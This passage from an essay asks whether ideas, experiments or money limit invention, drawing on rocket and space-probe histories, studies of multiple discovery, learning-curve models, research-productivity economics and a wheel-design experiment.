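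The Wrights ran many experiments before December 1903, but hardly any were full-system tests, so the commenter is right about aeroplanes and Crawford is right about experiments in general. Good reasoning let the Wrights replace slow, dangerous tests with quick, safe ones, but they still needed the glides in which they discovered the spin and learned to fly.

Money wasn't the Wrights' bottleneck. They estimated that they had spent less than $1,000. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had about $70,000, mostly from the War Department, and his piloted machine crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. Langley had also tested unpiloted steam models, which flew well in 1896. But a model flying straight with nobody aboard is weak evidence that a pilot can steer or that a frame several times larger will hold together. The Wrights had better research taste, meaning they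 were better at choosing which experiments to run. This one comparison can't show how often research taste matters more than money.

### Saturn V and the N1

NASA's engineers originally planned to test the Saturn V, the American Moon rocket, one stage at a time. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of the agency's crewed spaceflight programme, ordered "all-up" testing instead, in which even the first rocket would fly with all three stages live and a working spacecraft on top. The engineers developing the rocket initially thought this was reckless, but the rocket worked on its first flight, on 9 November 1967. The third Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968.

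The Saturn V's engineers made few test flights but many ground tests. Five F-1 engines powered the first stage. The burning fuel in an F-1 tended to pulsate violently enough to destroy the engine, and nobody could calculate how to prevent this. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and kept changing the plate that sprayed in the fuel. After about 2,000 full-scale firings, they had a design in which the pulsation died away within a tenth of a second. They also fired every complete first stage on a stand before it flew. Two second stages built for ground tests burst or exploded, in 1965 and 1966. By then NASA had also flown many smaller Saturn rockets, some with a version of the Saturn V's third stage. According to NASA's budget tables, the Saturn V cost about $6.4 billion between 1964 and 1973, out of roughly $25 billion for the Apollo programme.

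This testing still missed a fault. On the second flight, in April 1968, a second-stage engine shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. Engineers traced both problems to a thin fuel line. In ground tests, frost had formed on the cold line and damped its vibration, but no frost forms in the vacuum of space. When the engineers ran the line in a vacuum chamber, it broke. They strengthened it without needing another test flight, and the rocket's next flight carried a crew.

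The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage and about a third more thrust than the Saturn V. According to spinellis.gr's *What can software developers learn from the Soviet Moon Landing Program?*, nobody ever fired the 30 engines together on the ground. Explosive charges permanently closed some of the engines' valves, so engineers couldn't test an engine and then fly it. They apparently fired two engines from each batch of six and relied on the results for the other four. The stages also had to travel to the launch site by rail in pieces, which made them harder to test whole.

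All four launches failed, each for a different reason. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether firing the complete first stage on the ground would have revealed each fault.

| Launch | Engines off or rocket lost after | Main fault | Would a ground firing have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1969 | 68 seconds | Vibration broke fuel lines and started a fire | Probably |
| July 1969 | About 12 seconds | An oxygen pump exploded just before lift-off | Probably |
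| June 1971 | 48 seconds | Swirling exhaust made the rocket roll | Perhaps, with the right instruments |
| November 1972 | 107 seconds | Shutting off six engines at once burst their fuel lines | Probably |

Soviet engineers knew that such a test would help. Leonid Voskresensky, who ran testing at the bureau that designed the N1, argued for a stand big enough for the whole stage, but his superiors rejected it to save money and time. The engineers didn't lack ideas, since the N1's engines used a more efficient design than the F-1.

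The number of engines made their task harder. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing, five will all work 95% of the time, but 30 will all work only 74% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because the N1 could in principle fly with a few engines off. SpaceX's Starship has 33 engines on its booster. David (2026), in *SpaceX Report*, relays the company's account of a September 2026 flight on which one of them shut down during the climb and the mission continued.

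The Soviet engineers did learn from each launch. Their fourth rocket flew longest, and they were preparing another with engines they could test-fire on the ground before flight. But full launches were a slow and costly way to learn. The second N1 fell back and destroyed its launch pad, which took 18 months to rebuild. The government cancelled the programme in 1974. Russian accounts put its cost at about 3.6 billion roubles by the start of 1973, which is hard to convert meaningfully into dollars.

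### Spacecraft that nobody can repair

NASA and the Soviet Union could build another Moon rocket after a failure. In a one-shot project, the complete system must work the first time it is used, because nobody can repair it or try again. Most probes to other planets are close to being one-shot projects.

About half of all missions to Mars have failed, but success rates differ greatly between builders. NASA has succeeded in nine of its ten attempts to land there. Only one Soviet lander is known to have reached the surface in working order, and it stopped transmitting within two minutes. Designers can evidently learn to do well at a task they can't fully rehearse, although NASA also had better electronics and more landings to learn from.

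Yudkowsky argued in 2026 that people underestimate how hard such projects are. He compared the problem to flight, where wings keep an aeroplane up but gravity still acts on it, so it falls if they fail. Similarly, earlier tests and remote repairs make a space mission more likely to succeed, but still nobody can walk over to the probe and fix it.

One of his examples is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio so that they could fix unforeseen faults. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery, but accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and the engineers never regained contact.

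This is a weak example of failure on the first try, because the lander was designed to last 90 days and had already worked for six years. Also, as one reader of the essay objected, the update already contained the mistake before it left Earth. Engineers could have found it by loading the update into a copy of the lander's computer, without knowing anything more about Mars.

Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, is a better example. NASA lost contact with it in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators concluded that propellant had probably leaked past valves during the 11-month journey and reacted explosively when the spacecraft prepared to fire its engine. NASA knew the chemistry, had flown earlier probes and had tested this one, but it had adapted the design from Earth-orbiting satellites, whose valves usually need to hold for a much shorter time.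 A better reasoner might have asked what 11 months of cold would do to the valves, but would probably have needed a test to find out.

More careful reasoning about existing measurements could have prevented the Hubble Space Telescope's blurred pictures, which NASA discovered after launching the telescope in 1990 at a cost of about $1.5 billion. The manufacturer had polished the edge of the main mirror too flat by about two thousandths of a millimetre, because a lens in the device that guided the polishing was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Two simpler instruments had shown an error, but the staff dismissed their readings because they trusted the faulty device more. NASA had also decided not to pay for an optical test of the assembled telescope. Hubble was close enough for astronauts to visit, and they installed correcting optics in December 1993.

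In December 2021, NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope to a point 1.5 million kilometres away, where no astronaut could reach it for repairs. It had to unfold on the way, and NASA counted 344 parts or steps that could each have ruined the mission by failing, but all of them worked. Before launch, engineers had folded and unfolded the sunshield, cooled the mirrors and instruments in a vacuum chamber for about three months, and shaken the spacecraft hard enough in 2018 to loosen some of its fasteners. They had also put motors behind each of the mirror's 18 segments so that they could correct an error in its shape, like Hubble's, from Earth. The project took about $10 billion and many more years than NASA had planned, and the money paid for this adjustable design and for very thorough partial tests.

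Yudkowsky thinks engineers succeed at one-shot projects mainly because they choose easy ones, where well-understood physics implies that the design should work if nothing surprising happens. In his view, an aerospace engineer would refuse to use the same methods to make a virus that stops ageing, because nobody knows what a working design would look like. He applies the argument to superintelligent AI, which he thinks people would have to get right on the first serious try after practising only on weaker systems.

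Some critics accept that there is a first try that counts, but think its outcome depends on how well the lessons from earlier, safer tests carry over. Spaceflight has examples on both sides. The Saturn V's fuel line passed its ground tests only because of the frost. But in 2012 NASA successfully lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars from a hovering rocket platform, although it could not rehearse the whole manoeuvre on Earth. Engineers had tested the parachute, radar and engines separately and simulated the complete landing many times. The critics are right that this is a question of degree, but nobody has a good way to measure how much will carry over to something as unfamiliar as a superintelligence.

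### First flights and reliability growth

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he criticised how NASA had developed the Shuttle's main engine. Makers of aircraft engines usually study the materials first, then test separate parts, then assemble the engine. The Shuttle's designers assembled the whole engine with relatively little study of its materials and parts. When a turbine blade cracked in a test, the cause was difficult to find and the design was expensive to change.

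The N1's engineers made the opposite mistake by testing the engines but never the whole stage. Testing parts separately makes it easier to find the cause of a fault, but some faults arise only when the parts work together. Someone better at reasoning would still want both kinds of test, though perhaps fewer of each.

Most builders do not find every fault before the first launch. By common estimates, around half of new rocket types have failed on their first flight. Since 2000, Atlas V, Delta IV, Falcon 9, Vulcan and New Glenn have all reached orbit on the first attempt, while Falcon 1, Electron, LauncherOne, Alpha, Terran 1 and Spectrum did not. In this incomplete list, the failures came mostly from young companies with little money, and the successes from richer or more experienced ones. But Japan's H3 also failed on its first flight, in 2023, even though its builders had launched rockets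 for decades.

Relying on past experience sometimes causes failures. The first Ariane 5 destroyed itself less than a minute after lift-off in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, and the new rocket's greater sideways speed produced a number too large for the program to handle. More thought and computing could have replaced the failed flight, since the engineers could have found the error on the ground by simulating the new rocket's flight path with the real software.

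After a failure, engineers find the fault, correct it and test again. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the failure rate of several kinds of machine fell in a regular way during this process, much as unit costs do on a learning curve. The relation is

failure rate after testing for time T = r × (T/T₀)^(−a)

where r is the failure rate after an initial period of testing T₀, and a is typically between 0.3 and 0.5. The improvement is called reliability growth.

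Suppose that, after 10,000 seconds of test firings, an engine fails about once every 800 seconds, and that a is 0.4. If a flight takes 160 seconds, the engine has about an 18% chance of failing. Ten times as much testing divides the failure rate by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, which lowers the chance of failure to about 8%. Reducing it to 1% takes nearly 18 million seconds of firing, or about 200 days without a break.

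Better reasoning can greatly reduce the testing a design needs, though it can't eliminate it. A designer who removes faults on paper, halving the failure rate at every point, reaches the same reliability with less than a fifth of the testing. A designer who learns more from each failure, raising a from 0.4 to 0.5, needs about 4 million seconds of testing instead of 18 million.

Feynman counted perhaps 16 serious failures of the Shuttle's main engine in 250,000 seconds of operation. At that rate, the engines would have had about 13 serious failures during the Shuttle's 135 missions, each of which used three engines for about eight and a half minutes. Only one engine shut down early in flight, in 1985, because of faulty temperature sensors. The comparison is rough, because NASA inspected engines between flights and some test failures would not have stopped an engine in use. But it suggests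 that engineers can make a design very reliable, even after a troubled start, if they keep finding and fixing its faults.

### Starship and the Space Launch System

NASA put a modified version of the same engine on its new Moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS). The rocket reached orbit on its first flight, in November 2022, and took four astronauts around the Moon on its second, in April 2026. SpaceX, by contrast, has launched Starship 15 times since April 2023 and used the flights, several of which ended in explosions, to find the rocket's faults.

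Starship's recent flights have gone better. The twelfth, in May 2026, introduced a third version of the rocket. *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the thirteenth, in July, addressed problems from the twelfth. According to *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (Cameron and Kovac, 2026), the thirteenth flight released working satellites, but the booster's landing burn appeared to fail and the booster exploded when it hit the sea.

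Starship first reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, on 28 September. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, but the other five burned longer to compensate, as David explains. SpaceX then cut the mission from ten hours to three as a precaution, according to KERA News' *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas* (2026). Taking fourteen flights to reach orbit makes progress look slower than it was, because SpaceX had kept earlier flights just short of orbit so that a broken ship would fall back into the ocean.

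On Starship's fifteenth flight, in November, the upper stage spent most of a day in orbit and returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) calls this the first catch of the spacecraft. SpaceX had already caught three boosters and flown two of them again, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. It lost the booster on this flight. HotAir's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (2026) quotes the SpaceX commentator Dan Huot, who said the booster had detected a problem with its guidance, navigation and control and diverted to a landing at sea.

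Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote in a post quoted by HotAir that the booster ran short of fuel because its engines performed slightly below expectations. He proposed to improve the engines and to shut most of them down about a second earlier on the climb, which would leave enough fuel for landing. A margin that small is hard to predict without flying. He added that the loss would not delay the programme, because better designs were already in production or on the test stand. He has an interest in playing down a failure, but if he is right, SpaceX builds new versions faster than it can learn from flying the old ones. More launches would then help less than they seem to, since each one partly tests a design the company has already replaced.

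This way of learning is expensive. SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship by May 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX’s upgraded Starship V3 completes debut test flight from Texas* (2026). But SLS cost more, even though NASA rarely flew it. NASA's inspector general, who audits the agency, put the cost at $23.8 billion for 2012 to 2025, according to Ex Terra JSC's *OIG Recommends Transition of SLS Production to Commercial Service Contract*.

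NASA had hoped to save money by reusing engines and boosters already tested on the Shuttle, but the contracts to adapt them rose by about $6 billion and fell more than six years behind schedule, SpaceNews reports. NASA's inspector general expects each of the first four SLS launches to cost at least $4.2 billion for the rocket and its Orion crew capsule together, according to Columbia Gorge News. At that price, NASA can't afford to launch an SLS only to find out which parts fail. NASA also plans to cancel or repurpose four related systems with contracts worth $5.9 billion, including a more powerful upper stage, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects After Mission Termination* (2026).

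SpaceX has therefore spent about $1 billion per flight and NASA about $12 billion, but these figures don't show which method is better, because the two rockets have different purposes. SLS was ready to carry people on its second flight, and Starship still isn't after 15. But SLS throws away its engines and boosters on every flight, while SpaceX is trying to make the first fully reusable rocket, so it could rely less on earlier designs and had more to learn by flying. The costs aren't directly comparable either, since SpaceX's total includes factories and launch pads that it will use for later flights.

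NASA's current plan for returning to the Moon uses both rockets and adds a rehearsal. Artemis III, once planned as the landing, will instead test docking in Earth orbit. NASA aims to launch it in summer 2027 (Aerospace America, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*, 2026). Four astronauts will ride an SLS and practise docking with test versions of landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin (NASA, 2026). The landing is due on the next mission, in 2028. SpaceX's lander must refuel in Earth orbit before it can go to the Moon, and no Starship has yet refuelled another in space.

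## Statistics on invention across many technologies

Famous projects such as the atomic bomb, the Saturn V and Starship may be unusual. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting across hundreds of inventions, but almost nobody records which ideas were missing.

### Several inventors at once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. Sociologists call it multiple discovery when several people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 cases. For instance, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and four astronomers noticed sunspots around 1611.

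Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that an invention needs able people and earlier inventions to build on. Inherited ability can hardly change within a few generations. So if several people invent the same thing within a few years, after centuries in which nobody did, the last earlier invention it needed had probably just become available. The telephone fits this pattern well. Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire at different pitches, and sending a voice was a small step from that. A century earlier, even the most able inventor had no batteries or electromagnets to work with.

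In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further. He thought most discoveries with a single discoverer would have had more if researchers didn't drop a project when somebody else published first. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had more. Merton also found that other scientists, about thirty in all, had independently made at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries. He concluded that a genius speeds science up by doing the work of many ordinary scientists, but that science would eventually make the same discoveries without any particular genius.

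This doesn't yet show which input was scarce. Inventing the telephone required parts that hadn't been available earlier, but developing calculus required other people's mathematics, so in that case the missing prerequisites were ideas.

The lists are also seriously flawed because their compilers looked for coincidences and nobody counted the inventions that happened only once. The 148 cases therefore can't show what share of inventions were coincidences. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that many entries group different devices under one name, such as "steamboat". Only about a fifth of Merton's cases fell within a single year, and about a third stretched over ten years or more, which is long enough for later inventors to have heard of the earlier work.

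A 1974 survey by Warren Hagstrom avoids some of this problem because it started with scientists instead of coincidences. More than three fifths of about 1,700 American academics recalled that someone else had published their result first at least once. Multiple discovery is therefore a common experience, but if it happens to a scientist only once or twice in a career, most of that scientist's results are still unduplicated.

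Chance alone might produce the pattern of multiple discoveries. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand people reaching blindly into a tree with a thousand ripe apples. On average, 368 apples would have no hand on them, another 368 would have one, and 264 would have two or more. The psychologist Dean Simonton later compared this kind of model with a longer list of 579 multiple discoveries, in which 449 had two discoverers and 104 had three. If m is the average number of people who find each discovery within reach, the model predicts 3/m times as many discoveries by two people as by three. The actual ratio is 4.3, so m is about 0.7. At that value, half of the discoveries within reach have no discoverer, 35% have one and 16% have two or more.

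Multiple discoveries, which supposedly show that inventions are inevitable, are therefore about as common as they would be if people were overlooking half of the discoveries available to them. This estimate is rough, because the model treats all discoveries as equally easy and Merton's discouraged researchers would raise the true average. But it removes the apparent conflict between multiple discovery and inventions that came long after they were possible, since the same process produces both.

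### Inventions that came late

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls inventions of this kind "ideas behind their time". His example is experimental economics, in which volunteers trade under controlled rules. Adam Smith could have tried it. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. It needed little more than wood and string, yet people had been weaving for thousands of years before Kay invented it.

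The bicycle is the usual example of a late invention, and its history is detailed enough to check what caused the delay. The last column of the table is a judgement about when workshops could first have made each part.

| Step | Date | Could workshops have made it earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Two wheels in line, with the rider's feet pushing on the ground | 1817 | Yes, centuries earlier |
| Pedals on the front wheel | 1860s | Yes, centuries earlier |
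| Large, light wheel with wire spokes | About 1870 | By a few decades at most |
| Chain to the rear wheel, steel tubes, ball bearings | 1885 | Hardly |
| Air-filled tyre | 1888 | Yes, Robert Thomson patented one in the 1840s |

A shortage of materials explains much of the wait between 1870 and 1885, but it doesn't explain why nobody built the wooden machine of 1817 in 1600. Jason Crawford also considered bad roads and competition from horses, but he gave most weight to the deeper causes that few societies had wealth to spare for tinkering or admired tinkerers.

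A missing idea may also have delayed the bicycle. Earlier inventors of human-powered vehicles mostly built heavy four-wheeled carriages, and it isn't obvious that a person can balance on two wheels in line. Riders found out by trying. Gwern's *Timing Technology* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought nobody could have designed a bicycle from theory and that builders had to go through thousands of odd models first. If Dyson is right, inventing the bicycle required an experiment, though a cheap one that any wheelwright could have run. A better reasoner might at least have seen that the experiment was worth trying.

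By contrast, people foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough, according to *Timing Technology*. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says that somebody could have built his device for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but that nobody was paying attention. Oculus offered its first headset to the public in 2012. If Luckey is right, the lack of adequate parts delayed virtual reality by about fifty years, and inattention delayed it by about five more.

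Gwern finds the same thing in many products of the 1990s and 2000s. Visitors to the MIT Media Lab in the 1980s could hear fairly accurate descriptions of smartphones, but most of the people who gave those descriptions made no money from the idea because their timing was off by a few years. In electronics at least, people usually seem to have the ideas early.

Neither kind of example shows how common such cases are. People remember late inventions because they look obvious in hindsight, and they remember early visions that came true but forget the ones that didn't.

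### First versions and what follows them

The first working version of an invention is usually of little use. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, gives examples. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient. The first laser produced a spot too faint to photograph for publication.

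Korzekwa suggests that inventors reach a milestone by giving up everything that doesn't help them reach it. Theodore Maiman, for example, built the first laser with a design that few of his rivals expected to work, while they pursued more practical designs that were harder to get right. The clearest exception in the collection is the atomic bomb, which had to be a usable weapon from the start because the fuel was scarce and the war was urgent.

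A technology can improve enormously after its first version. The greatest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the laser appeared in 1960, that intensity doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Fifteen years at the faster pace multiplies intensity by about a billion, whereas 15 years at the old pace would have less than tripled it.

People who improve a laser need ideas too, so experiments and money can't be credited with all of this. Reasoning would have helped with the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which took a whole day to carry a short message and failed after three weeks. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had already worked out how signals spread along a very long cable, but the company's electrician rejected the theory and ruined the cable with high voltage.

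Korzekwa didn't test these patterns rigorously and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. The collection also began as a search for sudden jumps in performance, so it probably overstates how fast things improve after a breakthrough. The claim that first versions are poor is safer. It implies that a machine for producing first versions would speed up progress only if somebody also did the long work of improving them.

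### Learning curves

The improvement is often surprisingly regular. A learning curve describes how a product's unit cost c falls as the total number produced, y, grows:

c = A × y^(−α)

where A is a constant and α is the rate of learning. Each doubling of total output multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). A typical factor is 0.8, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32, so the 200th aeroplane costs 80% as much as the 100th and the 400th costs 64%. The engineer Theodore Wright reported the pattern for aircraft in 1936, and others have since found it in products from transistors to solar panels. Reliability growth in engines has the same mathematical form.

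McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, showed that trial and error with no reasoning at all can produce such a curve. In their model a product has many components, and its cost is the sum of theirs. Changing one component forces changes in the others that depend on it. In the simplest version every component affects d components, counting itself. Inventors then repeat four steps:

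1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that it affects.
3. Draw a new cost for each of them at random.
4. Keep the changes if the new costs add up to less than the old ones, and otherwise discard them.

Suppose first that components don't affect one another, so d is 1, and that each attempt to improve a component is equally likely to produce any cost between 0 and 1. An attempt has a 50% chance of improving a component that costs 0.5, but only a 10% chance of improving one that costs 0.1. A successful attempt halves the cost on average. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, and after t attempts the expected cost is 1/(1 + t).

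If three components must change together, all three new costs have to be low at once. The chance that they add up to less than the current total C is C³/6, as long as C is below 1. Halving C makes success eight times rarer. In general the cost falls as

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how rare cheap versions of a single component are, and equals 1 when all costs are equally likely. With γ = 1 and d = 3, a doubling of attempts multiplies the cost by 0.79, very close to the typical learning curve. With d = 10 the factor is 0.93, and halving the cost takes 1,024 times as many attempts. The total number of components doesn't affect the slope in the long run. A large product can improve quickly if its parts are independent, and a small one slowly if they aren't.

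In real designs, some components are harder to improve than others. A component can improve when inventors work on it or on another component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. Over time, the slowest-improving components come to make up nearly all of the cost. If there is only one, the cost stays flat for long stretches and then suddenly drops, but if there are several, their separate drops average out into a smooth decline. BASF's bursting reactor tubes were one of these slow-improving components.

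The model shows that learning curves can arise without clever inventors, but it doesn't rule out that skill matters. McNerney and colleagues write that an intelligent designer should do better than random trials, and that γ partly reflects how good inventors are at finding improvements.

Reasoning could enter the model in two ways. First, a designer could reject nine bad attempts out of ten on paper, which has the same effect as making ten times as many attempts. With d = 3, this cuts the cost at any given time to 46% of what it would have been, but doesn't change the slope of the cost curve. Second, a designer could rearrange the product so that only two components have to change together instead of three, which makes the curve steeper. A thousandfold increase in attempts then divides the cost by 32 instead of 10. The model keeps the arrangement of components fixed, so it leaves out this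 second kind of reasoning, which may be the most valuable thing a good engineer does.

It also counts attempts, which nobody records, so economists use total output as a stand-in. This raises the question of whether making more of a product causes its cost to fall.

### American production in the Second World War

Costs might fall because workers and engineers learn by producing. They might also fall over time as better tools and methods arrive from elsewhere. In that case, lower costs would increase sales, and the learning curve would have cause and effect backwards. These two explanations are hard to separate with ordinary data. If total output grows 30% every year and the cost falls 10% every year, a curve based on output and a curve based on the calendar fit equally well.

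François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer looked for a period in which output didn't follow price, and chose the Second World War. The American government ordered tanks, ships and aircraft because it needed them, not because they had become cheap. Orders shot up and later levelled off or fell as the fighting changed, so total output and the calendar no longer moved together. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), they fitted an equation of roughly this form to many military products:

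log(cost) = constant − α × log(total output) − b × (years elapsed)

Experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the fall in costs.

This is some of the best evidence that people learn from production itself. Half of the gain came with building, and even a brilliant planner would have had to predict what the workers found out on the line. But neither half corresponds neatly to ideas, experiments or resources. The time trend can include inventions made elsewhere as well as better machine tools. The experience term can include new equipment that the government paid for along with the orders. The Liberty cargo ships are a classic example of learning by doing, but Peter Thompson (2001) found that investment in the shipyards and a decline in the ships' quality accounted for a large part of the gain that earlier studies had credited to learning.

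### More researchers for the same growth

Learning curves follow a single product. Across whole industries, economists more often compare progress with the number of people doing research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide one by the other:

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of about 35% a year. Maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by about 7% a year. Yields of major American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew 6- to 24-fold. For the American economy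 as a whole, *Below the Surface* (2026) cites a 41-fold fall in research productivity since the 1930s.

Michael Webb, one of the four economists, thinks a discovery is naturally a percentage. At a conference described on the blog Slate Star Codex, he argued that a new material that makes room for 5% more transistors does so whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. He was answering the objection that it is unfair to compare a percentage with a head count, since a 35% increase meant a thousand or so extra transistors per chip in 1971 and hundreds of millions in 2014.

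Slate Star Codex accepts the numbers but finds them unsurprising. If growth kept pace with the number of researchers, the American economy would be growing by about 50% a year. The blog argues that steady progress from exponentially growing effort is so common across fields that we should expect it by default. Its favoured explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. In 1669, for example, an alchemist found phosphorus by examining urine. By contrast, to make element 117, an international team shipped a rare isotope from Tennessee to Russia, put it on a film at one site and bombarded it in an accelerator at another.

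The idea behind element 117 was no harder than the one behind phosphorus. Chemists knew there was a gap in the periodic table and roughly how to fill it, but the experiment had become harder and the equipment more expensive. Chips are similar. Researchers showed in the 1980s that extreme ultraviolet light could print very fine patterns on silicon, but manufacturers began large-scale production with it only in the late 2010s. "Harder to find" is therefore a misleading description of what the ratio measures. The number of researchers in the ratio is total research spending divided by a researcher's wage, so a laboratory that buys an expensive machine is counted as having hired more people.

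In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimate how American patent applications between 1968 and 2019 depended on researchers and on research capital, such as laboratories and computers. They find an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.7 to 0.8. They conclude that researchers lack the capital to find new ideas, and that the ideas themselves aren't getting harder to find. If both inputs had equal weight, that elasticity would mean that unlimited researchers working with the same capital could multiply the output of ideas by at most 5 to 16.

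The result fits the view that resources are the bottleneck, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Capital per researcher slightly less than doubled over the period, so Davidson's warning about extrapolating from small changes applies too. Growiec and colleagues also base their measure of capital on official figures for research investment, which include researchers' pay, so the measure partly counts past thinking as capital.

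### Patents and growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from economic growth, so if good ideas went unused, they would measure a fall in research productivity. Asterisk gives the example of seed breeders, who might keep producing better varieties that farmers don't buy, perhaps because switching is risky. Yields would stall, and this would look like a shortage of ideas in the data.

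*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas separately, using patents. It matches American patents to census records of nearly all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Earlier studies often used only publicly traded companies, whose share of patents fell from 63% to 55%, or focused on manufacturers, whose share fell from over 70% to about 30%.

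Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about one and a half times their initial level among all firms but fell among listed companies. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s. To check that firms weren't just patenting trivial inventions, Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthroughs", patents whose wording differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then dropped, but ended above their initial level.

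They also found that the association between patents and growth has strengthened. In the first five years of the data, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By the last five years, the figure was 3.7 points. Over the four decades, patents predict just over a quarter of the sales growth of patenting firms. The growth that patents don't explain weakened, particularly after the early 2000s.

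This contradicts Bloom and colleagues less than the title suggests. Both teams find that research spending rose steeply while growth didn't. They disagree about the cause, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure research productivity. Growiec and colleagues report both measures for the same data. Patent applications per researcher rose by about 1.1% a year, or roughly three quarters over the period. But because the stock of patents also grew, new applications per researcher as a fraction of that stock fell by about 1.3% a year, or roughly half. Research therefore became more productive if a new patent adds a fixed amount to what a society can do, but less productive if progress means adding a constant percentage. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results predict more patents from more research, but not faster growth in the stock of patents.

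Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms keep some inventions secret and changes in the law can alter how much they patent. A steady link between patents and growth makes a collapse in patent quality unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that unpatented ideas mattered more and became scarcer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that economists dispute the claim that research productivity is falling and also criticise the alternatives to it.

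Asterisk attributes the problem to markets, citing evidence that the average firm's productivity is growing as fast as before but that the best firms no longer take as much business from the rest. Fort and colleagues suggest more tentatively that knowledge may now spread less easily between firms. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a huge supply of artificial researchers is what the economy needs. If the obstacle comes after the invention, the extra researchers would produce many more inventions but add much less to growth. That would still be technological progress of a kind, because an unused invention remains available.

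### Smarter inventors

None of these statistics can show what much better reasoners would do, because nobody can observe how the same history would have gone with smarter inventors. Ogburn and Thomas's argument depends on human ability staying the same. The data cover increases in researchers, equipment and output, but very little variation in how well people think.

Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied the emigration of German Jewish scientists to the United States in the 1930s. They compared the fields of chemistry in which the émigrés had worked with those of German chemists who stayed behind. After 1933, patents by American inventors in the émigrés' fields rose by 31% relative to the other fields. A few exceptional people evidently made a large difference, even in a country that already had good laboratories and plenty of chemists. But they also brought what they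 had learned in German laboratories, so some of the increase came from earlier experiments.

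## Controlled experiments on understanding, ideas and execution

Historically, the quality of inventors' thinking has rarely changed while their tools and materials stayed the same. Experimenters can create this situation by giving one group a theory, an adviser or somebody else's idea and comparing that group with one that works without such help.

### Faster wheels without better theories

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on whether people can improve a device without understanding it. They built a wheel with four spokes, each holding a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions. Students in Lille, France, tried to arrange the weights to make the wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible.

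Two principles determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while weights further out at the top, or on the side facing down the track, help it start. These principles conflict, so the best wheels are compact but slightly lopsided.

The students worked one after another in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The first students' final wheels averaged 124 metres an hour. By the end of the chains, the average was 146. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the available improvement. Each chain tried at most 25 of the 20,736 possible arrangements.

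After the attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5. Guessing among the three permitted answers would give 3.3, so the students had some understanding of the wheels, but the later ones understood no more than the earlier ones.

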